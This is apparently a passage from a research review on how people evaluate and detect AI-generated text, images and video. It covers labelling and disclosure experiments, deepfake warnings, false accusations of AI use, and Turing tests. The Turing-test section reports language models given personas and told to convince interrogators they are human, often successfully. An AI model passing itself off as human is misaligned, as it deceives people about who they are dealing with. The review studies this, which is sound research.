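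Comparing the results with the blind group's doesn't reveal which label caused the 7.5-point fall, because every labelled pair carried both an AI label and a human one. The fall may reflect doubts about GPT-4, respect for Queneau, the celebrated author named on the human label, or both. To separate these, the researchers would need pairs in which only one passage had a label. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and again found a bias towards the human label, but only AI models acted as judges. This is weak evidence about people, since the models' choices swung by 34.3 points in the main experiment, two and a half times as much as people's.

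On one exercise, swapping the labels shifted people's and AI judges' choices in opposite directions. The task was to write a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's version avoided it, while GPT-4's used it nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version as the better lipogram, but only 6 of 33 did when it carried the human label. Among the AI judges, 11 of 38 chose it with true labels and 23 of 36 with the labels swapped. Too few people took part to rule out chance, but there is no sign that the AI label helped them notice the forbidden letters. Across all 30 styles people favoured the human label, but they did not do so here, where they could check for the fault by counting letters.

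### Larger swings in everyday writing

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) used the same three conditions for more ordinary writing. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chose the more readable of two paragraphs, the better summary of a news article, or the text that better supported a claim. In each pair, a person had written one text and a language model the other. The workers made about 1,800 choices for each task under each condition. The table shows the share of choices that went to the AI text, with the literary-style results for comparison.

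| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swing between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Rephrasing a paragraph | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| Summarising an article | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Supporting a claim | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

Zhu and colleagues describe a preference of "over 30%" for texts with the human label, which is a relative increase. Correct labels raised the share of evaluators who chose the human-written paragraph from 48.8% to 64.8%. That is a rise of 16 percentage points, or about a third of 48.8%.

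They also report that workers could not tell the texts apart without labels, but that holds for only two of the three tasks. Workers were wrong about which text was human 49.9% of the time for paragraphs and 50.1% for arguments, but only 43.1% of the time for summaries. Getting 57% of some 1,800 guesses right is too far above half to be luck. Workers could therefore identify some of the AI summaries, and as a group they still preferred the AI summaries.

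Asking the unlabelled workers to guess which text was human alerted them that the other was by an AI, so their ratings were not blind. A worker who decided that text 1 was the human one may then have preferred it for that reason. This probably had little effect on the averages for paragraphs and arguments. The guesses were right about half the time, so any extra preference for the supposedly human text would have gone to AI and human texts about equally.

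The swings are more than twice as large as in the literary experiment, and neither study explains why. One possible reason is that Queneau's and GPT-4's passages differed in obvious ways. In the science fiction exercise, Queneau invented alien words, while GPT-4 mostly turned the bus into a shuttle. Two competent summaries of the same news story differ much less, so the workers may have relied more on the label. Another possible reason is that the workers were doing quick jobs for 42 to 60 cents each.

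Zhu and colleagues read a sample of the AI texts and noticed no invented facts. But they planted no errors and had no answer key, so the experiment can't measure whether workers who saw labels found more of whatever faults were there. The swapped condition does rule out the explanation that labels simply made people read more carefully and notice real weaknesses in AI writing, because the AI texts gained 17 to 22 points when they were presented as human.

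### What people look at

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded eye movements to see how people use labels. Forty people without medical training read answers to health questions and rated how much they trusted them. Health professionals wrote some answers and GPT-4o wrote the others. Each answer was labeled as human or AI, and the label could be false. Trust averaged 3.80 out of 5 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label.

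Participants looked more at the answer when the label named an AI, and more at the label when it named a human. Sun and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny of AI-labelled answers. The human label could equally have reassured people, so that they read less. No participant saw an unlabelled answer, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

Reading times in two other experiments give some support to the reassurance idea. In the literary-style experiment, readers took about 116 seconds to reach a verdict without labels and about 90 seconds with them. In the fallacy experiment described earlier, readers also finished sooner when the researchers credited the comments mainly to a human. People may put less effort into judging for themselves when they see a name they trust.

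Sun and colleagues did not test whether participants noticed mistakes in the answers. A person can look longer at a sound answer and still wrongly trust it less. Participants preferred GPT-4o's answers whatever the label. With true labels, its answers scored 3.78 and the professionals' scored 3.67, so accurate labelling narrowed GPT-4o's lead but did not remove it.

### Marking down the work or its author

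Telling evaluators how someone worked can change their opinion of that person. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 407 essays and stories from people who wrote alone, used ChatGPT to polish their drafts, or had it write the first draft. They asked 786 other people to rate these texts from 1 to 5 stars. They truthfully told about half of the raters how each text was written and did not tell the rest.

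Disclosing ChatGPT's role lowered the ratings of both essays and stories that it had drafted. When it had only polished the text, disclosure lowered the ratings of stories but not of essays. Telling raters that a writer had worked alone made no clear difference. Raters therefore marked AI-assisted work down compared with when they were told nothing, whereas in the fallacy experiment most of the effect came from the human label.

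Raters who knew that ChatGPT had drafted an essay also disagreed more about how to rate it. If disclosure had mainly helped them notice the same weaknesses, their ratings should have been closer together. They may instead have disagreed about how much credit the writer deserved, especially since they were also deciding whom to shortlist for a bonus.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, report an experiment in which 1,026 engineers at a large technology company rated identical Python code and the competence of the colleague who wrote it. The engineers were told that the colleague had worked either with or without AI, and they rated the colleague's competence 9% lower if they believed that AI had helped. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, gives the competence scores as 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, on an 11-point scale. The difference in the code's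 rated quality, 7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it, was not statistically significant.

So the engineers gave the programmer a lower rating, but their ratings of the code were not detectably lower. Part of this penalty could be reasonable, since working code is weaker evidence of someone's skill if a machine wrote half of it. But the penalty was 0.83 points for a woman and 0.41 for a man, and nothing in the code could justify that difference.

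### Familiarity with AI

The competence penalty came from engineers who had not adopted the company's own AI coding assistant. They took off 0.90 points for using AI, while adopters' ratings did not change significantly. After a year, only 41% of the company's engineers had used the assistant even once.

Butler and colleagues think familiarity also explains why they found no penalty at Microsoft, where nearly all of the 447 engineers in their study used AI to write code. The engineers completed 1,788 reviews, each of code with a note that ended by stating either that AI had assisted or that no AI was used. The researchers also varied the author's job title between the lowest engineering grade and the much more senior "Principal".

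Disclosing AI changed the rating of the author's competence by −0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.061. A senior title raised the competence rating by 0.178 and the rating of the code itself by 0.148, although the code was the same. Neither the disclosure nor the title changed how many comments reviewers left. The effect of seniority shows that the ratings could register a bias when there was one.

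Butler and colleagues did not ask reviewers whether they had seen the AI disclosure, so it is unclear how many did. The disclosure was one sentence in a short note, while the job title was at the top of the page beside the author's name and photograph. Optional written feedback provides indirect evidence. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses when the note disclosed it and in 7 of 236 when the note denied it, so at least some had read the sentence.

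Butler and colleagues calculate that the earlier competence penalty would be about −0.28 on their scale, well outside the interval around their null result. But if only half of their reviewers noticed the disclosure, any effect on those reviewers would appear at half its real size, so the interval for them would extend to about −0.26, almost as large as the earlier penalty. The study is therefore good evidence that a routine disclosure did little harm to authors at Microsoft, but weaker evidence that engineers who notice a disclosure are unaffected by it.

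The study also does not show whether disclosure helped reviewers find faults, because Butler and colleagues did not report how many of the planted bugs the reviewers found.

The familiarity explanation is also uncertain because the two companies differ in far more than their use of AI, and engineers in the earlier study chose whether to adopt the assistant. Those who already looked down on AI-assisted programming may have avoided it. Consistent with this, Çıtak reports that in a survey of 919 engineers from the same research, adoption was 61% among those who expected little damage to their manager's opinion of them and 33% among those who expected a lot. To test whether experience removes the penalty, researchers would have to choose at random who gets to use the tool before the reviews begin.

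Li and colleagues found that the drop in scores for texts ChatGPT had drafted came mainly from raters who knew ChatGPT less well, who took off 0.39 stars for essays and 0.28 for stories. But for stories ChatGPT had only polished, the drop came mostly from raters who knew it well, who took off 0.26 stars. Familiarity may change which uses of AI people object to.

### A label that people believed but that changed little

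In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 1,601 participants read AI-written arguments for policies such as paying college athletes, and support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. According to the preprint, the AI label changed that rise by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the messages were or how willing they were to share them. In the published version, 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it, which makes the null result easier to interpret.

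The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages beforehand, so even a reader who checked every claim would have had no reason to lower the accuracy rating. Because careful and indifferent readers would have produced the same result, it is not evidence that these readers were careless.

Among readers who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. An AI label would only have confirmed what nearly a third of these readers already believed, which limits the difference it can make. These responses date from July 2024. If more people now suspect AI by default, at least in impersonal writing, the gap between an AI label and no label should have narrowed since.

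Prior experience with AI tools did not change the label's effect on persuasion. Older readers were the exception to the general pattern, as text labeled as AI persuaded them about three points less than text labeled as human.

### When a label moves ratings

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from how the researchers collected judgments. When people have to pick between two texts that are about equally good, a slight preference for human work can decide which one they pick. On a rating scale, the same preference moves the score by only a fraction of a point. The 0.13-point trust gap in the health experiment is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the ratings. If people saw two equally good answers side by side and picked the one they trusted more, a gap of that size would mean that about 56% picked the one with the human label. Swapping the labels would then change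 the share choosing a given answer by about 12 percentage points, close to the 13.7 points in the literary experiment. This rough calculation treats people's impressions of the two answers as independent, but it suggests that a small difference in ratings and a large difference in choices can reflect much the same bias. Zhu and colleagues found swings of over 30 points, which are too large to explain this way.

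The effect of a label also depends on what evaluators are judging. Labels have changed ratings most clearly when people were choosing between similar texts, deciding how much to trust an answer they could not easily check, or deciding how much credit an author deserved. They had little effect when people judged whether a policy was a good idea, or when Microsoft engineers, nearly all of whom used AI at least occasionally, rated a colleague's code. The human label matters too, because a famous name or a claim of expertise can raise a score without any prejudice against AI. No experiment has varied all of these conditions, so it is still uncertain which matters most.

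A label can also change how many faults a reviewer finds without changing the rating. A reviewer who expects AI code to contain bugs might look harder, find two more, and still give the code the same score because they expected those bugs.

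## Experiments that warn people AI may be present

In label experiments, researchers tell people which work came from an AI. Teachers, moderators and ordinary readers rarely have that information. At most, they know that some of the essays, videos or messages they see may come from an AI, and must work out which. Experiments that give evaluators only a warning recreate this situation. Most measure how well people identify the source rather than how well they find faults, but the researchers usually know the correct answers, so the results can help show whether a warning makes people sharper or just more suspicious.

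### What people assume without a warning

The University of Michigan experiments mentioned earlier, reported in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), provide a baseline. In them, 647 American adults each read one email, such as a thank-you note from a friend or a nanny's job application, and rated the sender on traits such as sincerity. One group was told that a human had written the email, another that an AI had, and a third that it could have been either. The fourth was told nothing about the source.

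People who knew an AI had written the email thought much less of the sender. But those who knew nothing about the source rated the sender about as highly as those who believed a human wrote it. They showed no suspicion, even though 46% of all participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

For the alerted group, Zhu and Molnar compared the ratings with what a reader who is unsure of the source should think:

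I(unsure) = p(human) × I(human) + p(AI) × I(AI)

I(human) and I(AI) are the reader's impressions of a sender who definitely wrote the message and one who definitely used AI, and each p is the probability that the reader gives to that source. If those impressions score 6 and 4, a reader who thinks both sources equally likely should give a 5, while a rating of 5.6 implies that the reader sees only a 20% chance of AI. The alerted group's ratings were much closer to the human ratings than to the AI ones, so by this model its members still thought AI unlikely after the researchers had raised the possibility. A reminder had a stronger effect in an earlier COVID-19 study by Molnar. People judging someone who dined indoors ignored the chance that this person was unvaccinated until the researchers mentioned vaccination, and then their judgments matched the equation.

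Warned readers may also have thought AI use quite likely but felt it unfair to rate a friend lower on suspicion alone. The uninformed readers' assumptions are also uncertain, because they are inferred from those readers' opinion of the sender. In the policy-message experiment described earlier, when asked about the source, 31% of readers who saw no label said an AI had written the message. People may suspect AI more readily in a political argument than in a friend's email, or the question itself may have suggested the idea.

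Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and new material, including text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* that the results were the same, and that people who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely to suspect others of doing the same. All the participants were American. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so people may be warier when they have something to lose.

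Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory proposes that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie or a warning from someone else. This usually works because most statements are honest, but people miss many of the lies they are not looking for. Zhu and Molnar's readers seem to assume in a similar way that a text's author is human. Someone who always assumes this has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, so a warning can easily raise both.

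### Looking for one deepfake among five videos

An early test of such a warning used deepfakes, AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never did. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed about 1,080 British adults five short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine clips and heard nothing about deepfakes, and 34.1% of them said they had noticed something out of the ordinary. Another group, also given no warning, saw a deepfake in place of one of the clips, and 32.9% said they had noticed something. Treating these figures as a false-alarm rate and a hit rate gives a d' of almost exactly zero. Both groups most often picked out a genuine clip as odd.

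The remaining group saw the same clips as the second, but Lewis and colleagues first explained what deepfakes are and warned that at least one of the five was fake. Afterwards they asked these participants to select the fakes. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and nothing else.

The difference between 21.6% and 32.9% doesn't show that the warning made people worse, because the two groups had different tasks. Unwarned participants only had to say whether anything seemed odd, and could say yes because of a strange edit or poor sound. Warned participants had to classify all five clips correctly. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who is right about 65% of videos would get five in a row right only 12% of the time. To measure how the warning affects sensitivity, researchers would need to show sets with and without a deepfake to both warned and unwarned people, and ask everyone the same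 question.

The strict scoring also understates how well participants could spot the deepfake. Among the warned participants who selected just one clip, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. The other 45% of warned participants selected several clips, and Lewis and colleagues counted them all as wrong, even if their choices included the deepfake. The share who selected it could therefore be anywhere from 21.6% to about 67%. However, 78.4% of the warned participants wrongly selected one or more genuine clips. The warning's phrase "at least one" may have encouraged them to look for more than one deepfake.

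Knowing about deepfakes beforehand seems to have made people more suspicious but not more accurate. When all five clips were genuine, participants who already knew of the technology were 14 percentage points more likely than others to report something odd. Adding a deepfake did not increase their reports significantly more than it increased those of other participants.

Newer studies also suggest that people rarely notice good fakes unless they are looking for them. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants judged the identity of the person in each video instead of choosing between real and fake. Their answers, brain activity and eye movements did not reliably distinguish deepfakes from real videos. Participants did somewhat better in *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), where they classified 18 videos as AI-generated or human-made and got 62% right. Their average d' was 0.66 with a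 criterion near zero, which corresponds to flagging roughly 62% of the AI videos and 36% of the human-made ones. The two studies used different videos and questions, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of alerting people.

### How a warning can help with fakes and hurt genuine videos

Lewis and colleagues use a simple Bayesian model to explain why a warning can have both effects. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a video really is fake once a viewer has judged it to be fake:

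P(fake | judged fake) = hπ / [hπ + f(1 − π)]

Here h is the viewer's hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and π is the prior probability that a video is fake. The numerator is the share of all videos that are fake and that the viewer flags. The denominator adds the share that the viewer flags by mistake.

Suppose that 20 of 100 videos are fake, and that unwarned viewers flag 50% of the fakes and 20% of the genuine videos. They flag 10 fakes and 16 genuine videos, so 38% of their flags are correct. Now suppose that a warning raises the hit rate to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 40%. Viewers then flag 14 fakes and 32 genuine videos, and only 30% of their flags are correct. Their d' hardly changes (from 0.84 to 0.78), so the warning has mostly lowered their criterion, which means they are more willing to call any video fake.

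Accusations become more reliable only if the hit rate grows by a larger proportion than the false-alarm rate. The share of correct accusations would have been 47% if the warning had raised the hit rate to 70% and left the false-alarm rate at 20%. When the hit and false-alarm rates are equal, the formula reduces to π, so the viewer's verdict adds no information.

According to Lewis and colleagues, warnings can increase false alarms in two ways. A platform may attach one to a genuine video by mistake, or seeing warnings may make people doubt videos that carry none. They conclude that warnings could help or harm overall.

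The formula covers only the videos that viewers reject. In the example, 89% of the videos they accept after the warning are genuine, up from 86%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid believing a fake might tolerate the extra false accusations for that improvement.

### General and specific warnings

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) compared a general warning that deepfakes exist with a specific warning that the video participants were about to watch was a deepfake. The video showed a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a version with another man's face swapped in. Each version came with no warning, the general warning or the specific one, so the specific warning was false for the real recording.

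Afterwards participants rated whether the video was a deepfake and whether the official was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

| Warning | "It is a deepfake": fake video | "It is a deepfake": real video | "He is guilty": fake video | "He is guilty": real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.33 | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 1.88 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1.29 |

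The general warning did not make people more likely to think they were watching a deepfake, but it did make them less willing to believe the confession, even when the recording was real. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend avoiding general warnings.

The specific warning made people more likely to call either video a deepfake, but the increase was larger for the fake one. The gap between the two videos was 0.91 points among viewers who got this warning and almost zero among unwarned viewers. The warning may have helped people see real signs of manipulation. But the difference between the increases was not statistically significant, and each group had only 34 to 40 people, so the experiment is inconclusive.

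Participants' explanations are just as hard to interpret. Of the 28 people who saw the fake video with a specific warning and recognized it as fake, 20 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only 12 mentioned the warning. The warning may have prompted them to look for defects and find real ones, or they may have expected defects and mistaken ordinary features for them, which would be confirmation bias.

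In a later experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. This time, falsely warning people that the real version was a deepfake barely changed their belief about it (from −0.60 to −0.39), so people do not always accept a specific warning.

Recognising a fake did not always stop people from relying on it either. In the bribery experiment, 47 participants who saw the fake with one of the two warnings said that it was a deepfake, but 21 of them still judged the official guilty because of what he said in it. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional set-up may have confused some participants about what counted as evidence. Still, an evaluator can evidently identify the source correctly and misjudge the content.

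### Teaching people what to look for

A warning gives people a reason to be suspicious but no information about what an AI image looks like. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* tested training that provided this information. In a 30-minute session, an expert showed 32 US intelligence analysts common flaws in AI images, including impossible anatomy, waxy skin, objects that could not work and inconsistent shadows. The analysts judged 40 images before the session and 40 different ones afterwards. Half saw one set first and half saw the other first, so the researchers could compare results on the same images with and without training.

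The analysts' d' rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003) with no significant shift in criterion, although the slides contained far more AI images than real ones. The real images may have helped prevent a bias toward judging images to be AI-generated. They were chosen to include flaws, such as compression damage and poor focus, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is AI-generated.

The analysts mostly got better at catching AI images, without flagging more real ones. Comparing each set of images with itself gives a gain of about 3 percentage points on real images and 8 on AI images, which fits the reported changes in d' and criterion. The study reports that the improvement came mainly from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points, but that figure is the interaction term in a regression. In this design, the term largely reflects how much harder one set of images was than the other.

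Some earlier training worked less well. The paper describes a study in which training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Another study found no significant improvement from written checklists without example images.

Some of the analysts' gain could have come from practice, because no group judged the second set of images without training. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of AI-written news, readers became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 judgments. After about 30, they became less accurate and increasingly answered "fake", apparently from fatigue. The analysts took their second test right after training, on images from 2024 generators. Nobody knows how long the skill lasts or whether it works on newer images with fewer visible flaws.

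### Recognising AI-written text

In early studies, people recognised AI-written text little better than chance. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, job and holiday-rental sites. In the main experiments, participants identified the source correctly only 50% to 52% of the time. Neither paying them for accuracy nor telling them immediately whether they were right made much difference. In an earlier experiment on the language model GPT-3, summarised in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), guidelines and examples raised accuracy to only 55%.

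Participants agreed with each other more often than chance would predict, so they were not guessing at random. They shared some wrong ideas. For example, they took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although texts with mistakes were 15% less likely to be AI-generated. They also thought writers who mentioned their family or used "I" were human, but AI texts did both about as often as human texts.

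Jakesch and colleagues also asked 1,300 other people whether the texts were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who wrote them. These readers rated 13.6% of the AI texts nonsensical and 12.7% repetitive, compared with 9.6% and 7.1% of the human texts. A rule based only on those two complaints would have identified the source correctly 58.8% of the time, though it had the advantage of combining the opinions of two or three readers per text. Still, readers looking for faults noticed some differences that could help identify AI text, and the people trying to identify it made poor use of them.

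Experience with language models may explain why some people detect AI text much better than others. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked nine freelancers to judge whether magazine and newspaper articles were AI-generated, as half of them were. Five often used language models for writing or editing. On the first 60 articles, these five flagged about 93% of the AI articles and 3% or 4% of the human ones, which gives a d' of about 3.2. The other four flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, for a d' of about 0.1. They were almost as confident as the experienced group, averaging 4.0 out of 5 against 4.4.

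The experienced freelancers knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the others were suspicious of any fancy word. The experienced freelancers also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than language models do, whereas Jakesch's participants believed the opposite.

Five people is a very small group. Russell and colleagues started with one freelancer who edited AI text daily and scored almost perfectly, which could have been luck or unusual talent. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did about as well, which is better evidence that something in their background matters. It may not be their use of AI, because people who edit for a living might be closer readers anyway.

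The five continued through 300 articles, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or rewritten to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong only once. Individuals were less reliable. One caught none of the 30 AI articles in the hardest round, and another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round that used Claude, a model this person had never tried.

Later findings on experience are mixed. Before their training, the intelligence analysts who used generative AI daily wrongly flagged 18.5% of real images, compared with 40.5% for those who rarely used it, though each group had only about ten people. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters did well at spotting AI-written survey answers, probably because the respondents had made little effort to disguise them. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found no relationship between chatbot use and either d' or criterion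 in a form of Turing test. Experience may help only when people have a reason to look for AI, since the heavy AI users in Zhu and Molnar's experiments had no such reason and were as trusting as everyone else.

Readers without special experience still struggle to recognise AI writing. In *Can Humans Tell?*, they rated AI-written and human-written news almost identically when asked about the source. Many readers also seem to treat falsehood as a sign of AI. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised 58.6% of false AI-written texts as AI work but only 44.6% of truthful ones. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that doubts about a news item's truth were among the main reasons people gave for thinking an AI had made it. Warned readers who use this shortcut will tend to overlook accurate AI writing and suspect people who get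 their facts wrong.

People will also name a human author when there is none. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 251 judges which of two opinion pieces a human had written, without telling them that both writers had an AI chatbot. Most of the submitted text matched the chatbot's output almost word for word. In 54% of choices, judges picked the piece by a writer who expected a detection check, although Tabach found no measurable difference between those writers' texts and the others. The significance test treated all 1,999 choices as independent even though they concerned only 41 texts, so the small preference may be due to chance. Judges could not answer "both" or "neither", so the task could not show whether they suspected that AI had written both pieces.

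### When suspicion falls on human writers

Half of the articles in Russell and colleagues' test were AI-generated. If AI work is rarer than that, a larger share of accusations will be false. If ten of 100 essays were AI-written, and judges had the same hit and false-alarm rates as in the first round of that test, a typical experienced judge would correctly accuse about nine writers and wrongly accuse about four. A typical inexperienced judge would correctly accuse about six and wrongly accuse about 47, so almost nine in ten accusations would be false. These rates come from professionally edited journalism and could be worse for students' essays.

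Molnar told Dolan that vigilance among university instructors can turn into "full-on paranoia", and pointed to lawsuits by students whose colleges had failed or expelled them over suspected AI use. *LLM or Human?* (2026) warns that as readers come to associate certain words and patterns with AI, they may discriminate against people who naturally write that way. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails and thought this happened because of being autistic. An autistic student who had a similar experience thought her "formulaic" style might resemble AI writing. These cases show that such harm occurs, but they can't establish how often.

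Sometimes an accusation of AI authorship is mainly a complaint about quality. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) found suspicions of AI authorship in 4.4% of 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, but some reviewers of gardening books also suspected AI. Some reviewers had evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean generic or shallow. Dibia did not know who had written the books, so a false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from the reviews.

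A teacher who is unsure may turn to detection software, which can make the same kind of mistake. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts an early test of seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers wrote without AI. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The average fell to 11.6% after the researchers had an AI revise the essays, so an honest student could have looked less suspicious by using AI. Some newer detectors do much better. The leading commercial ones in Russell and colleagues' test wrongly flagged less than 3% of the human articles, though professionals had written those.

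## Turing tests and other live conversations

In a live conversation, evaluators can ask questions, which they can't do with a finished essay or video, so knowing about AI could improve their questions as well as their judgments. Researchers have studied such conversations mostly through the Turing test, in which an evaluator (the interrogator) chats by text with a partner (the witness) and tries to tell whether the witness is a person or a machine. The test measures only how well people identify the source, but its transcripts also record what people ask when they suspect an AI.

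### One witness or two

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a three-party test in 1950. The interrogator chats with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. Many later researchers used a two-party version with a single witness, which needs fewer people online at the same time.

Interrogators in a two-party Turing test know only that the witness might be an AI, while those in a three-party test know that exactly one of the two witnesses is. *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) describes three-party tests at the Royal Society in London, where the organisers asked all 30 judges to confirm by email that they understood that one witness in each pair would be an AI.

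An interrogator in a two-party Turing test has to guess how common AI witnesses are, and that guess can decide the verdict before the conversation starts. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen ran a public two-party test in which 1,979 people played 6,845 games. They discarded 2,104 of these games because the interrogator's previous three witnesses had all been AIs, often for lack of other people online. Players' comments suggested that such a run led them to expect another AI.

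In a two-party test, the share of AI witnesses that pass as human means little without the same figure for people. In the 2023 test, the most successful version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of its games, while interrogators judged real people to be human 66% of the time. They therefore flagged about 50% of these AI witnesses and 34% of the humans as AI, which gives a d' of about 0.4. This is poor but better than guessing. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, where GPT-4 passed 54% of the time and real people passed more often.

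Overall accuracy can mislead too, because it depends on the share of witnesses that are AIs. About 83% of the games that Jones and Bergen analysed in 2023 had an AI witness, so a player who always answered "AI" would have been right that often.

### Picking the machine over the person

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a preprint, reports the largest recent three-party experiment. In it, 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, took turns as interrogators and human witnesses in 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports the same experiment and an additional one.

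Some of the language models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background facts such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when it used the persona and in 36% when it didn't. They chose ELIZA only 23% of the time, so they were paying enough attention to catch a weak imitation.

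To check whether five minutes was too short for proper questioning, the researchers had 205 other Prolific participants play 396 games of 15 minutes, which contained nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59.3% of the time, the older model LLaMa-3.1 55.6% and ELIZA 16.8%.

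The drop from 73% to 59% can't be attributed to extra time alone, because the model also changed. LLaMa-3.1 played in both experiments, and Prolific participants judged it to be the human in 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones. More time may have helped them, but with only about 150 games in each group, the nine-point difference could be due to chance. Within the long games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

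### Sensitivity in a forced choice

A general leaning towards "AI" distorts a two-party test, because a suspicious interrogator will flag more machines and more people. It doesn't distort a three-party test in this way, because the interrogator has to pick one of two witnesses as the human. If the interrogator picks the one who seems less machine-like, suspicion of everyone makes both witnesses seem more machine-like but doesn't change which one is picked.

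A *forced choice* like this also allows a simple calculation of sensitivity from accuracy, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the real person:

d' = √2 × z(accuracy)

The formula includes √2 because the interrogator compares two uncertain impressions, and their difference varies √2 times as much as either one alone. The formula makes the usual assumption that both impressions follow bell curves with equal spread. It also assumes that the impressions are independent and that the interrogator doesn't favour the witness on either side of the screen.

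Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with the persona were right 27% of the time. The z-score for 27% is −0.61, so d' is about −0.87. The table gives d' for the other witnesses, calculated with the same formula.

| AI witness | Length of game | Chosen as the human | Interrogators' accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% | 27% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% | 44% | −0.21 |
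| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% | 62% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% | 64% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | 77% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% | 79% | 1.14 |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% | 41% | −0.32 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% | 44% | −0.21 |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% | 83% | 1.35 |

Random guessing would give a d' of 0. A result far below that means interrogators noticed real differences between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion from them. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73% of the time. Each interrogator met GPT-4.5 at most once, so the d' describes the group, and some individuals may have interpreted the differences correctly.

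Informal writing was probably one of the misleading cues. In their 2023 test, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators often cited slang or abbreviations as a reason for judging an AI witness human, but rarely did so when judging a real person human. Telling the models to make more spelling mistakes also generally helped them pass. The readers in Jakesch's study, by contrast, had taken grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI.

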